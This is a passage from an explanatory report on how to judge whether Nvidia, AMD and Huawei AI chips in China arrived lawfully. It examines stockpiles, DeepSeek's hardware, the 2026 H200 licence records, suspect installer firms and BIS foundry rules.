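Repair also damages the evidence. In July 2025 Reuters found about a dozen firms in Shenzhen that specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, mostly H100s and A100s. One handled up to 500 a month. Typical work included replacing circuit boards and faulty memory. A processor moved to a replacement board may end up with another unit's label, and perhaps its stored serial number. Workshops also keep broken chips for parts, so a repaired module can contain components with different histories.

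An H100 in a Chinese repair shop is strong evidence that diverted H100s are in use, because almost none could have been in China lawfully at the time. An A100 is only weak evidence of diversion, because someone who bought it before the cut-off may also need a repairer once the warranty has run out. Nvidia told Reuters that only the company and its approved partners could provide the support customers need.

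### Shipments through Hong Kong

Nvidia was allowed to ship A100s and H100s out of Hong Kong for a year after the first cut-off, so some genuine shipping papers are weaker evidence of earlier arrival than they appear. On 1 September 2022, a day after disclosing the licence requirement, Nvidia reported that Washington had authorised "A100 and H100 order fulfillment and logistics" through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports*, 2022). Washington also allowed it, until 1 March 2023, to make the exports needed to support US customers of the A100.

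Neither permission opened the Chinese market. Akash Sriram of Reuters reported that Chinese customers still needed licences, and TechTarget took the Hong Kong clause to mean that Nvidia could ship from there to customers outside China. The licence requirement treated Hong Kong as part of China. A May 2023 waybill for H100s sent from Nvidia's Hong Kong warehouse to Frankfurt is therefore unremarkable, but a shipment to Shenzhen would have needed a licence.

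The A800 and H800 needed no licence until 23 October 2023, and Nvidia warehoused much of its stock in Hong Kong, so a Hong Kong waybill for H800s from that summer is what one would expect from a lawful sale. Any claim of a licence from the first few months after the October date is doubtful. Fortune (2024) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in February 2024 that the US government had not yet granted the company a licence for its restricted chips.

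### What the cloud companies stockpiled

The August 2022 notice took effect immediately, so nobody could rush in A100s in response to it, but Chinese companies had time to prepare for the 2023 limits. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia processors for 2024. ByteDance alone reportedly had at least 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in stock and nearly 70,000 A800s on order.

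Orders are a poor guide to what arrived. Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for 2023 by the end of October, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Fortune, which put the business at risk at $5 billion. The 100,000 A800s therefore probably reached China before the cut-off, along with an unknown and perhaps small part of the 2024 orders that Nvidia was trying to bring forward. Counting the whole $5 billion as legacy stock would overstate that stock several times over.

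The companies' own remarks a few weeks later fit that picture, though none gave a number.

| Company | What it told investors in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | It had one of China's largest stocks of AI chips, had been first to order the H800, and could develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations |
| Baidu | Its reserve would let it keep improving its Ernie model for another year or two |
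| Alibaba | It cancelled the planned spin-off of its cloud business, citing uncertainty from the US chip rules |

ByteDance is private and holds no public earnings calls. Tencent's statement is the most useful because its president, Martin Lau, named the H800, which had been on lawful sale for most of 2023. The statement is evidence that Tencent holds many H800s that arrived before the cut-off. It does not prove that any particular H800 did, and an executive facing worried shareholders has a reason to make the company's stock sound ample.

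The second rush was for the H20. The Information reported in April 2025 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter of the cut-off were far smaller, so a large share of those orders probably never shipped. In May, Lau again told analysts that Tencent had a strong stockpile from earlier purchases, enough to train several more generations of models. Chips bought in 2023 could still be training models two years later, so a fleet's age is not evidence against the claim.

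### DeepSeek's H800s

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, is the best-known company to have made a public claim of this kind, and its claim was unusually specific. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, which covers the final training run but not the research before it. The figures are consistent, since 2,048 chips running day and night would take about 57 days to reach that total. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, published in May 2025, gives the same number of chips.

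Even if true, the claim does not prove that the chips were older stock, because neither paper dates the purchase and an H800 that Nvidia exported in December 2023 would have trained the model just as well. The claim also does not cover all of DeepSeek's chips. The company's sister fund had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and in September 2025 DeepSeek acknowledged using A100s in preparatory experiments for its next model, R1.

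In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls began. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia knew its direct customers, but it had an obvious interest in denying the allegation and would not necessarily know about chips that smugglers had bought from others.

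In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, released findings from Nvidia's internal records. Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and an internal report stated that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours", according to The Hans India's *Nvidia's Support to DeepSeek Raises U.S. Concerns*. The internal report probably repeats DeepSeek's own account rather than independently confirming it, because both the figure and the phrase about "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" that Moolenaar quoted also appear in DeepSeek's technical report. Moolenaar accepted that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a legitimate commercial partner in 2024. Nvidia's response addressed military use but not the chips' origin.

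Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a forensic study by Will DePue, gave the first independent check on the hardware. It looked for traces of each published model's initial random numbers, whose arrangement depends on the type of chip that generated them. DeepSeek's V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving starting values, and a B300, from the later Blackwell generation, could not, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). DePue separately estimated that V3 required 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

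Those results rule out many possibilities, but not the allegation that mattered in 2025, because the H800, H100 and H200 have the same fingerprint. V3's chips are probably legacy. The H800 was on lawful sale in the right months, the quantity is modest, and nobody has published evidence that DeepSeek used H100s for that run. A dated invoice would resolve most of the remaining doubt.

The argument has since moved to newer chips, which cannot be defended as stock that arrived before the cut-off. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells, and Nvidia said it had seen nothing to support the report. In February 2026 a Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite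 US ban*. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and expected the company to remove any technical signs that it had used them. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

If DeepSeek did try to remove the signs, it missed some. DePue found that both V4 models, released that April, began training on Blackwell chips, and a physical B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, but it does not show that the same chips did the rest of the training. Unemployment Labs says it cannot establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the rules. DeepSeek could have rented them abroad, which was apparently lawful when the study appeared, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The rule of 19 November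 has since restricted rentals on that scale.

If the chips are in Inner Mongolia, as the official said, they were diverted, since no licence for Blackwells has come to light. The US government has not published the evidence for that location. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

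## Tracing chips shipped under US licences since 2025

Chips that reached China too late to count as legacy stock need a licence. Since 2025 the US government has approved licences for Nvidia's H20, and then for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Suppliers delivered far fewer H20s than they had expected to sell, and far fewer H200s than BIS approved.

### The H20 licences of August 2025

BIS began licensing the H20 in August 2025, about four months after the government stopped its sale. President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales, as Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reported. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not written this requirement into regulation, according to a transcript on AlphaStreet. Because the payment has no prescribed form, outsiders cannot use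 it to check whether a sale took place.

By November 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s sold under the licences, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, had said the H20 could bring in as much as $5 billion in one quarter if geopolitical issues receded, according to Fortune (2025). At the $12,000 a chip that the Institute for Progress assumes, $50 million buys about 4,000 chips, and at half that price about 8,000. A cloud company that claims to have received 20,000 licensed H20s in autumn 2025 is therefore almost certainly wrong.

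Nvidia designed the H20 for China, but in the quarter to July 2025 it also sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China, a sale that needed no licence. That is 13 times the licensed Chinese revenue. Anyone who sent those chips on to China would have needed a licence, so an undocumented H20 from late 2025 is more suspicious than one from 2024.

### The January 2026 conditions

The rule BIS issued in January 2026 lists nine certifications an exporter must supply for BIS to consider an application case by case. BIS also accepts a promise to supply them before the goods leave, so an approved licence does not prove that the exporter has met every condition.

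The exporter starts with the chip's specifications. The MI325X is just within the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 (the limit is 21,000) and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s (the limit is 6,500). The exporter must also explain any change to the specifications since launch, which makes it harder to sell a faster chip under an old name. Nvidia also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China, but the administration did not approve the request (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). A claimed licence for a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, is therefore almost certainly false.

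The exporter then reports how many chips of that model it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The total computing power of the chips it sends to China and Macau must not exceed half that of its US shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), but for a single model this is equivalent to counting chips. If BIS approved 75,000 MI325Xs for one Chinese buyer, AMD must have shipped at least 150,000 to US customers by the time it applied. The exporter also certifies that the Chinese orders will not delay US orders or use factory capacity needed for them. These conditions limit how many chips can lawfully reach China, but they do not help trace an individual chip.

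The conditions on customers are more useful. The exporter confirms that no party to the sale is on the Entity List, that the chips are not for military use, and that no barred user will get remote access. The ultimate consignee, the party named in the licence as the final recipient, describes how it screens its customers and secures its building. If the consignee rents out computing power, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other countries or territories, including foreign subsidiaries of companies based there.

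A large cloud company's customer list would go out of date almost immediately, because new customers sign up every day and the rule sets no schedule for updating it. The list is still a useful baseline, since an operator has to explain any Chinese company that appears in its usage records but was not on the list.

The rule also bars a consignee that rents out the chips from transferring model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to any end user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would forbid Alibaba from training a model on licensed H200s and publishing it for anyone to download. Such a breach would be hard to prove from the published model, because the H200 leaves the same traces in a model's weights as the H100 and H800.

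Before each shipment, a laboratory must confirm that the chips match the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters and do the testing in the United States, and have no financial interest in the sale. It tests only a representative sample of its choosing, and the rule does not set the sample size. If 50 chips in a shipment of 5,000 were falsely labelled faster models, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The rule also does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers. An individual licence could add that condition, but BIS does not normally publish licences.

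The policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia must first import its Taiwanese-made chips there and pay a 25% duty, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The BIS rule does not mention the 25%, although some accounts, including Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026), treat it as a condition of the rule. Forkast (2026) puts the price of an H200 at roughly $27,000, which would make the duty about $6,750 per chip.

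Checking for this detour through the US is the best single test of a claim that an H200 is licensed. The chip should have a US import entry, a duty payment, a laboratory certificate and a US export filing, all dated before its Chinese customs declaration. An H200 that flew straight from Taipei to Shenzhen did not arrive under this policy. US authorities should have their own record of each step and can spot a forged document, whereas a journalist has to rely on the operator's copies.

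Most of this evidence describes the position before export, and it is much weaker once the chips are in China.

| Condition | Evidence it creates | Who holds it | What it cannot show after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Specifications in the application | Exporter and BIS | Which model the operator is actually running |
| Half of US volume | Sales totals for each model | Exporter and BIS | Where any one chip went |
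| Customer screening | A description of the consignee's procedures | Consignee, exporter and BIS | Whether its staff follow them |
| Remote users | A list of intended users | Consignee, exporter and BIS | Who has actually logged in |
| Physical security | A description of the site's protection | Consignee, exporter and BIS | Whether the chips are still there |
| Laboratory test | A certificate based on a sample | Laboratory, exporter and BIS | Whether these are the chips from the tested shipment |
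| Route through the United States | Import entry, duty payment and export filing | US authorities and exporter | What happened after the chips left the country |

Applicants for AI chip licences must also submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. The order can be conditional on BIS's approval, so it is evidence of intent to buy, not of a purchase.

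### The licence records of November 2026

Outsiders normally cannot check a claimed licence, because US law keeps applications confidential. According to BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), the agency gives the information on request to the chairs and senior minority members of the relevant congressional committees. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that BIS had given Congress a confidential list of the H200 applications by July 2026. On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licence information on Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The committee called it the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history.

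The main source is a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, which covers December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to send 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). BIS must have approved all the H200s after 24 February, when a Commerce official told the committee that the department had not yet approved any H200 sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*.

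The committee highlighted four buyers, all of which are now on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says work with the Chinese military.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Chips requested | When the Pentagon listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | Disputed | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 950,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | June 2026 |

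Half of Tencent's chips were to come from Nvidia and half from AMD, according to *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) by RedState, a conservative site that reviewed the documents. Business Today reports that the Pentagon briefly listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February but withdrew the entries, so the companies were not on the list when BIS approved their chips. Chris McGuire, the former US official who also questioned the Megaspeed listing, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for listed companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

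That is a criticism of BIS's decisions and does not make the chips unlawful. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself block an export. The exporter had to certify that the chips were not for a military end user, so a Pentagon listing could matter if it showed that the certification was false. However, the EAR have their own definition of that term, and a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting it.

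The four companies account for 272,000 of the approved chips, which leaves about 608,000 for other buyers. Reuters' sources had named ByteDance among the approved companies in May.

The requested total is less reliable as a measure of demand. Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network, while Business Today reports that Tencent received everything it asked for. Both can be true if Nvidia withdrew the December application, filed before the January rule, and replaced it with a smaller one. The requested total of 3.4 million would then count some demand twice. The volume cap may also have kept approvals down, because approving every request would have required US sales of about 6.9 million H200s and MI325Xs.

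Some of the applications for the 2.56 million chips that BIS had not approved may still have been pending on 11 May, rather than refused. A company missing from the records may also still have a licence. According to Forkast, in July BIS cleared H200s for the server maker Maginfra and for ZTE Kangxun, a subsidiary of the telecom equipment maker ZTE, as well as AMD chips for a subsidiary of the software company Kingsoft. The New York Times later counted about two dozen approved companies.

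### "Approved, not shipped"

The decision records mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". A licence allows an exporter to ship but does not require it to, so the marking does not indicate any irregularity. It gives the licences' status as of May, six months before the committee published the records, and later accounts are consistent with it.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence on deliveries |
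|---|---|
| 24 February | A Commerce official says Nvidia has sold no H200s to China |
| May | BIS marks the approved licences as not shipped, and Reuters finds no deliveries |
| July | Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, says shipments have begun but calls them "very few" |
| August | Nvidia reports that H200s for China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to July |
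| 17 November | Nvidia reports $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, and says it has stopped shipping |

The August figure comes from The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). At $27,000 a chip, 1% of that quarter's revenue would equal about 33,000 H200s, and the $2.4 billion in the following quarter would equal about 89,000, or fewer if the Hopper total includes some H20s. Nvidia had probably sold China no more than about 120,000 licensed H200s by late October, less than 14% of the approved total. This estimate depends on the price and leaves out AMD's chips and anything Nvidia shipped between 25 October and the halt.

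These figures are mainly useful for refuting claims. Suppose Baidu had shown an auditor 10,000 H200s in April 2026, along with a genuine approval for 43,000. The chips could not have been exported under that approval, because no licensed H200 had shipped by then.

A company can also use the unshipped part of a licence to hide smuggled chips. If it has a licence for 40,000 H200s and has received only 5,000, it could buy another 10,000 from smugglers and still be well below its licensed quantity.

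The estimate also casts doubt on Financial Express' figure of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, roughly five times what Nvidia appears to have earned from licensed sales to China. Nvidia might still have owned the chips, or the figure might include chips that were ordered but never left the factory. The figure is therefore not a reliable count of chips about to enter the mainland.

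### China's own permission

Chips with a US export licence must still clear Chinese customs. In early 2026 Chinese customs was holding up H200 imports, and the Taiwanese server maker Inventec said units appeared to be "stuck on the China side", according to Particle.news' *U.S.-Approved Nvidia H200 Shipments Stall at China’s Border*. Inventec probably meant orders awaiting Beijing's approval. BIS had not yet approved any H200 exports, so any H200s physically at the border would have been shipped without a licence.

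Beijing was slow to approve purchases partly because it wants companies to use domestic chips, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the first H200s arrived more than eight months after Trump announced the policy in December. That would mean August, slightly after Kessler said shipments had begun. An H200 running on the mainland before the summer of 2026 is therefore very unlikely to be licensed.

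The delay also gave companies a reason to buy illegally, which might tempt those with a US licence but no Chinese permission. Resellers reported enquiries about smuggled H200s at roughly 50% above the official price, or about $40,000 each based on Forkast's price.

When China permits an import, the importer and the Chinese authorities hold an import approval and a customs declaration. US investigators can seldom obtain either document without the importer's help. Chips smuggled under Chinese law might still comply with their US licence, for example if an approved buyer received its licensed H200s in Hong Kong and took them into the mainland without declaring them. The buyer would then lack the customs declaration that could help prove compliance with the licence.

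If China approved purchases on condition that most of the chips stay outside the mainland, a company could break its US licence by complying. The January policy applies to end users in China or Macau, and BIS presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the chips elsewhere. Storing the chips in Hong Kong, which counts as China for US licensing, may be acceptable while the buyer waits, depending on the licence. The buyer would need separate permission from BIS to send them on to a data centre in Malaysia, and probably would not get it.

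### New Matrix, Maginfra and New Century Lettall

Licensed chips often pass through another company before they reach the buyer. Nvidia's applications name installers, which assemble the chips into servers and pass them on. Under the January rule, the ultimate consignee must describe its customer screening and physical security, but an installer need not. An installer must not be on the Entity List, but the published conditions do not require it to record which chip went into which server.

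New Matrix, a Beijing company that BIS had approved to assemble H200s, was 17 months old when the Times investigated it in November. Its registered address had changed from a compound where thousands of companies are registered on paper to an office that reporters found empty. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List, and to Wise Road's founder, Li Bin. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road. Tom's Hardware wrote that Li had founded New Matrix, but the Times did not report this.

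Maginfra's listed address was also deserted, apart from a few desks and chairs in a small locked room. Analysts told the Times they believed Maginfra was an offshoot of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, because the two share personnel and patents and both have government owners.

An empty office is weak evidence of diversion. Chinese companies often register at an address where nobody works, and an installer may assemble servers in another company's factory. But assembling thousands of servers requires a site, and nobody has publicly identified one for New Matrix or Maginfra. BIS's 2025 guidance on diversion includes empty offices, a minimal online presence and large orders from new customers among its warning signs. The ownership links are more worrying because they suggest who might want the chips, but they do not show that any chips were diverted.

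The committee's records add little to this evidence. Mast's press release mentions "possible chip-smuggling fronts", but the committee's summary cites public reports as the basis for its concern about New Matrix, Maginfra and a third installer, Aivres Systems. The committee was therefore probably repeating press findings, including those of the Times. The applications' risk ratings are also weak evidence, because according to the committee every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low", whether the buyer was well known or obscure.

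BIS replied to the New Matrix report that it checks all applications carefully, and Nvidia said the sales support American jobs, according to The Insider's Russian-language account of the investigation. In that account, neither BIS nor Nvidia explained where New Matrix assembles its servers. When the committee published its records, the Commerce Department pointed to the additional security requirements in the January rule. Nvidia said the approvals were "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes". Maginfra did not respond to the Times.

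An investigator who finds an H200 server that came through either installer should ask for Nvidia's list of the serial numbers of the chips it sent to that installer, the installer's record of which server each chip went into, and the consignee's receipt. If the three records match, it matters little that the installer's office is empty. If the installer cannot produce its record, the chip's status is unresolved, even if the licence is genuine.

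Published accounts sometimes disagree about whether a company is a buyer or an installer. The Times describes Shanghai Jiatang, which has roots in a state-owned supplier to the Chinese military, as licensed to buy H200s, while RedState lists it among the installers. The difference matters because Shanghai Jiatang would have had to describe its security and customer screening to BIS as a buyer, but might not have as an installer.

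A licensed buyer can also operate from premises owned by another company. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology, which has a licence to buy H200s, operates partly from a data centre owned by Range Intelligent Computing, a company that has sold cloud services to military contractors. Several of Yindun's executives are relatives of Range's founder. The licence is in Yindun's name, so an inspector would need to establish which machines in the building belong to Yindun and who can use them.

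Nvidia applied on 6 April 2026 to sell New Century Lettall Data Service 40,800 H200s, enough for 5,100 eight-chip servers. An investigation by the Times and the intelligence firm Strider Technologies, as summarised by RedState, found that New Century Lettall is the Hong Kong subsidiary of Century Litong. A sister of the former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diversion, has a significant stake in Century Litong. The investigation also found that Century Litong's parent owns 80% of a company that makes components for Chinese radar and missile systems.

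RedState does not report whether BIS approved the application. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and never will. If that is true, no H200 in China was lawfully obtained through a direct Nvidia sale to Lettall, and any invoice for such a sale is false.

The same investigation found that Century Litong delivered servers with H800s to a supercomputing centre in Shanghai in October 2023, but the Times could not establish where the company had obtained the chips. RedState's claim that the United States did not restrict the H800 at the time overlooks the notice to Nvidia of 23 October and the ban on knowingly supplying a Chinese supercomputer. The delivery may still have been lawful, depending on when the chips left for China, what the exporter knew and whether the centre's machine was large enough to meet the EAR's definition of a supercomputer.

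## Chinese-made accelerators that contain foreign parts

Cloud companies that cannot get enough licensed Nvidia chips can buy Chinese accelerators instead, and Beijing encourages them to. They then don't need to ask whether Nvidia had a licence, but US export rules still apply to the chips. An accelerator with a Chinese brand name may contain a processor from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Even one built entirely in China was probably made with American machinery.

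An accelerator's logic die does the calculations. It comes from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry in the world, and SMIC is the largest in China. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most HBM. A packaging plant joins the dies and memory into one component. The brand on the accelerator usually belongs to its designer, which may have made none of these parts.

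Huawei's Ascend 910C is one of the main Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. According to TechPowerUp, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that Huawei designed the chip entirely in China but relied on memory from Korea, dies mostly from Taiwan, and factory equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since September 2020 foreign foundries that use US technology have needed a licence to make chips for it. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since then. But in October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. A year later it opened several samples of the newer 910C and concluded that TSMC had made their dies too, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components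 in Top AI Chips* (2025).

Analysts believe the TSMC dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was a TSMC customer, according to Particle's *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited sources who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the Ascend 910B and that Huawei had all of them, according to TrendForce. SemiAnalysis put the stockpile at about 2.9 million, according to a Bloomberg article reposted on a forum as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*. A 910C consists of two 910B dies in one package, so these estimates imply at most about 1 million or 1.45 million 910Cs. The actual number must be lower, because Huawei also sells the single-die 910B and some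 chips fail during packaging. The Institute for Progress's figure of over 3 million covers TSMC's production for Chinese AI efforts generally, some of it lawful, so it is not a count of Huawei's dies.

In response to the 2025 teardown, TSMC said that the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip, and that it complies with export rules. This is compatible with the teardown, because TSMC's customer on paper was another company and Huawei could easily have used dies from before October 2024 in accelerators it assembled in 2025. In April 2025, US officials were considering a $1 billion fine for TSMC, according to the Institute for Progress.

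### Memory bought before the controls

The memory in the 910C samples was HBM2E, an older generation, from both Samsung and SK Hynix, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*. Both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. BIS began to control advanced HBM as a product in its own right with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, released on 2 December 2024. The Institute for Progress says that the plans leaked nearly six months earlier and that Huawei used that time to stockpile a year's supply.

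Most Chinese chip designers have a good defence if they bought their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before December 2024. Until the new HBM control applied, a company outside the Entity List could ordinarily import HBM from Korea without a US licence, so its older memory is legacy stock. Huawei cannot use this defence because it was already under the stricter rule of 2020. An intermediary that bought HBM in summer 2024 and passed it to Huawei would have got round that rule, even though HBM was not yet controlled for other buyers.

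The 2024 BIS control also doesn't cover HBM already attached to a processor. As the Institute for Progress points out, a good deal of HBM entered China this way, in H20s. Someone could in principle remove that memory and reuse it. A Korean memory stack dated 2025 therefore needs an explanation, but does not prove that anyone smuggled loose memory.

### BIS's guidance on using Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 BIS warned buyers and operators of such chips. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples of chips that BIS presumes to fall under General Prohibition Ten, which bans dealing in an item while knowing of a violation connected with it. BIS applies the same reasoning to any accelerator above its performance limits that a Chinese company designed or made, including those manufactured in China.

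BIS argues that producing one of these accelerators almost always involves at least one step that needs a licence. The designer sends its files to the foundry, the foundry sends the chips back, and a company on the Entity List may take part in the deal. Under the foreign-direct-product rule, which covers chips made with US technology, any of these can require a licence even if everything happens inside China. Unless BIS gave permission, a violation has probably occurred. Because BIS has published this warning, a user would find it hard to claim not to have known.

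Lichtenbaum (2025) explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS had used this technique before. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent breach of the rules, which warned anyone who might service them. That list identified particular aircraft, whereas the Ascend list covers entire models, so the presumption applies to a chip before anyone has examined its history.

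A company can rebut the presumption by showing that BIS authorised the transfer of the design to the foundry and the shipment of the chips back. BIS tells buyers to confirm this with their supplier beforehand. It also promises not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis, including destructive testing, which protects firms like TechInsights.

The ban's reach beyond the chip is disputed. Lichtenbaum, a former senior US export-control official, reports that BIS officials have told industry groups that supplying any part for a server containing such a chip could fall under the ban, and that they would also treat updates to software that supports the chip as servicing it. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, since a company that sells a cooling fan to a server maker is arguably neither using nor servicing the chip.

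BIS's first press release went further than the guidance, declaring that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS deleted the phrase within days but kept the guidance, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). The revised release refers only to "alerting industry to the risks". The first wording treated every use as a violation, whereas a risk leaves room for a company that has the right documents. The revision did not limit the warning to the United States, and the guidance still addresses companies abroad.

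The softer wording did not satisfy Beijing, which on 19 May accused Washington of undermining the trade truce the two governments had just reached in Geneva, according to Fortune (2025). Two days later the commerce ministry warned that any organisation or individual that implemented or helped implement the US measures could be breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as Wang (2025) reported in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*.

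### The rule for chip factories

The guidance came after the dies had been made, but BIS had already changed the checks required of foundries to prevent further production. Until 2025, a foundry had to judge whether a customer's design exceeded the performance limits, and the main warning sign was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS acknowledged that smaller chips could exceed the limits too. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company package it into a much more powerful product. Some contracts barred foundries from seeing the design files.

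The January 2025 rule relies on facts a factory can verify. A foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometre" generation or newer is a controlled data-centre chip. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the three ways a company could originally overcome this presumption. The November 2026 rule, which mainly concerns remote access, closed two of them to Chinese designers.

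| Way to overcome the presumption | Chinese designer, from January 2025 | Chinese designer, from 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is below the limits | Not available, because Chinese companies cannot qualify | Not available |
| The foundry packages the chip outside China and verifies its transistor count | Available | Closed |
| An approved packaging company verifies the transistor count | Available | Closed |

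Approved designers are companies that US agencies have vetted, such as Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and give their foundry information that it passes to BIS. Authorised designers need not have applied for approval until 31 December 2026, a deadline that BIS (2026) postponed from April. This is probably the weakest point left, because a front company in one of those countries would have to deceive only its foundry.

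A Chinese designer can no longer overcome the presumption just by keeping a chip below 30 billion transistors and leaving out HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Foundries and packaging companies also now need a licence to send a controlled chip to any country if its designer is neither approved nor authorised, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

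TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtain US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources. That would leave Chinese designers mostly with the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC has said only that it will comply with the rules. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the pause also affected designers outside China.

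A recent TSMC die in a Chinese product may therefore be lawful. A Chinese designer not on the Entity List could have ordered a small 7-nanometre chip in March 2026, had an approved company count its transistors, and received it without a licence, but the same order in December would need one.

### Replacing Nvidia chips with Chinese ones

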